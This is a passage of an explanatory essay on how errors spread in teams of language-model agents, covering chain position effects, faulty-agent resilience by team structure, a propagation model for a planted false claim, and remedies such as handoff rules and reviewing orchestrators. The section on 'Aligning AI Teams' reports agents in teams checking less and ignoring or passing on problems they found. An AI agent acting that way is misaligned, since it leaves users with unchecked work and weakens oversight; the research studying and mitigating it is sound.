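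A second experiment changed the order of the models, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 when it went last, so reading two earlier answers seems to account for a drop of about 0.09. Chains that ended with Llama scored about 0.27, so the change of model seems to account for a further drop of roughly 0.06. Factual accuracy was 0.79 when GPT-5.3 went last, about the same as when it went first. Llama's rewriting, rather than long chains in general, may therefore have caused most of the loss of correct information in the main experiment.

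### Where the faulty agent sits

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested how teams of agents cope when one keeps making mistakes. They inserted errors into agents' messages in six systems and compared three structures. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that can also talk to each other. In the other two structures, a one-way chain and a group of equals, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%.

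This agrees with the low error rates that Kim and colleagues found for centralized teams, but an agent at the centre can also spread errors. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim and followed it from agent to agent. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated it or depended on it. If sⱼ is the probability that agent j has adopted the claim, an agent that has not yet adopted it will do so in the next round with probability

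1 − Π(1 − β · sⱼ),

where the product runs over the agents whose messages it reads and β is the chance that one message persuades it.

In a centralized team, the fitted β was 0.67, so a worker that reads a coordinator holding the false claim has a 67% chance of adopting it after one round and 1 − 0.33² = 89% after two. In a decentralized team, β was 0.37, but an agent that reads three others holding the claim has a 1 − 0.63³ = 75% chance of adopting it in one round. The fitted chance of dropping an adopted claim was at most 2.5% per round, and zero in the centralized team. By the end, the claim had reached all the agents in the centralized team and 98% of them in the decentralized one.

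These findings are compatible if a coordinator can both stop errors and spread them. A coordinator that reviews its workers' output can catch one worker's error before the others read it, but an error that the coordinator makes or accepts reaches every worker with its next instructions. In a hierarchy, the coordinator therefore needs the most careful checking, yet in many systems it is the only agent whose output nobody reviews.

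### Checks that each agent leaves to the others

Adding agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied cooperative teams in which each agent had safety training. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than a single agent, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems they found or passed them on.

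Diffusion of responsibility is an established idea in research on people. In the bystander experiments Darley and Latané published in 1968, people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. Sociologists have described something similar in the decisions that led to the *Challenger* disaster.

One possible remedy is to give a single agent authority over the outcome. *Aligning AI Teams* and a 2025 paper by Naumov and Tao both conclude that this can prevent diffusion of responsibility, although they define that term differently.

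The study concerns safety rather than the accuracy of answers, so it does not show that such an agent would have caught the reader's missing $20. The mechanism could be much the same, though. The solver takes the reader's facts as correct, and the checker treats them as already compared with the question. An instruction that assigns this comparison to one agent adds almost no compute.

### What the remedies catch and what they cost

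| Remedy | What it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules at each handoff (*Maat*) | Missing fields; names that change between messages | Ordinary code, with no model call |
| An orchestrator that reviews results (Kim and colleagues) | Missing information and contradictions, more than wrong numbers | 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent |
| An agent that inspects messages, or agents that challenge one another (Huang, Zhou and colleagues) | Up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents | Extra model calls for reviews and challenges |
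| Tracing claims through messages (Xie and colleagues) | A false claim that agents keep reusing; stopped its final spread in at least 89% of runs | Checks on messages while the team works |
| Retrieved evidence for one chosen agent (Yu and colleagues) | Missing facts that the documents supply | 16% more tokens, plus the earlier measurements |
| One agent with authority over the outcome (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Problems that each agent leaves to the others | A change to the instructions |

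The success rates in the table are not comparable because each study inserted different errors and counted success differently. The 96.4% figure is a best case, and it measures recovery from deliberately inserted mistakes, which may be easier for models to correct than the mistakes they make naturally.

Fixed rules are a sensible first step because they take little compute and don't share the models' tendency to miss certain errors. A rule that requires the reader to fill in "amount paid" and "change received" would catch the missing $20, but not a $10 entered by mistake. Catching that mistake requires an agent to compare the message with the question. Like an evaluator in tree search, a reviewing agent helps only if it accepts correct messages more often than wrong ones.

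Checking every message separately also misses some errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that a system can fail even when each of its parts works as designed. In the earlier hierarchy example, the coordinator asked how much the buyer handed over, and the worker correctly replied $50. An inspector that saw only this exchange would approve it. The system also needs one call at the end, with the full question in its prompt, to compare the final answer with the original task.

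None of these comparisons helps when the question contains false information. The agents in Yu and colleagues' experiments lost the most accuracy when they all received the same false input. Another reviewer given that input will usually approve the answer that follows from it. The team can detect the error only with outside information, such as a retrieved document, a test result or, in the orange problem, the shop's receipt showing that the buyer got $20 back.
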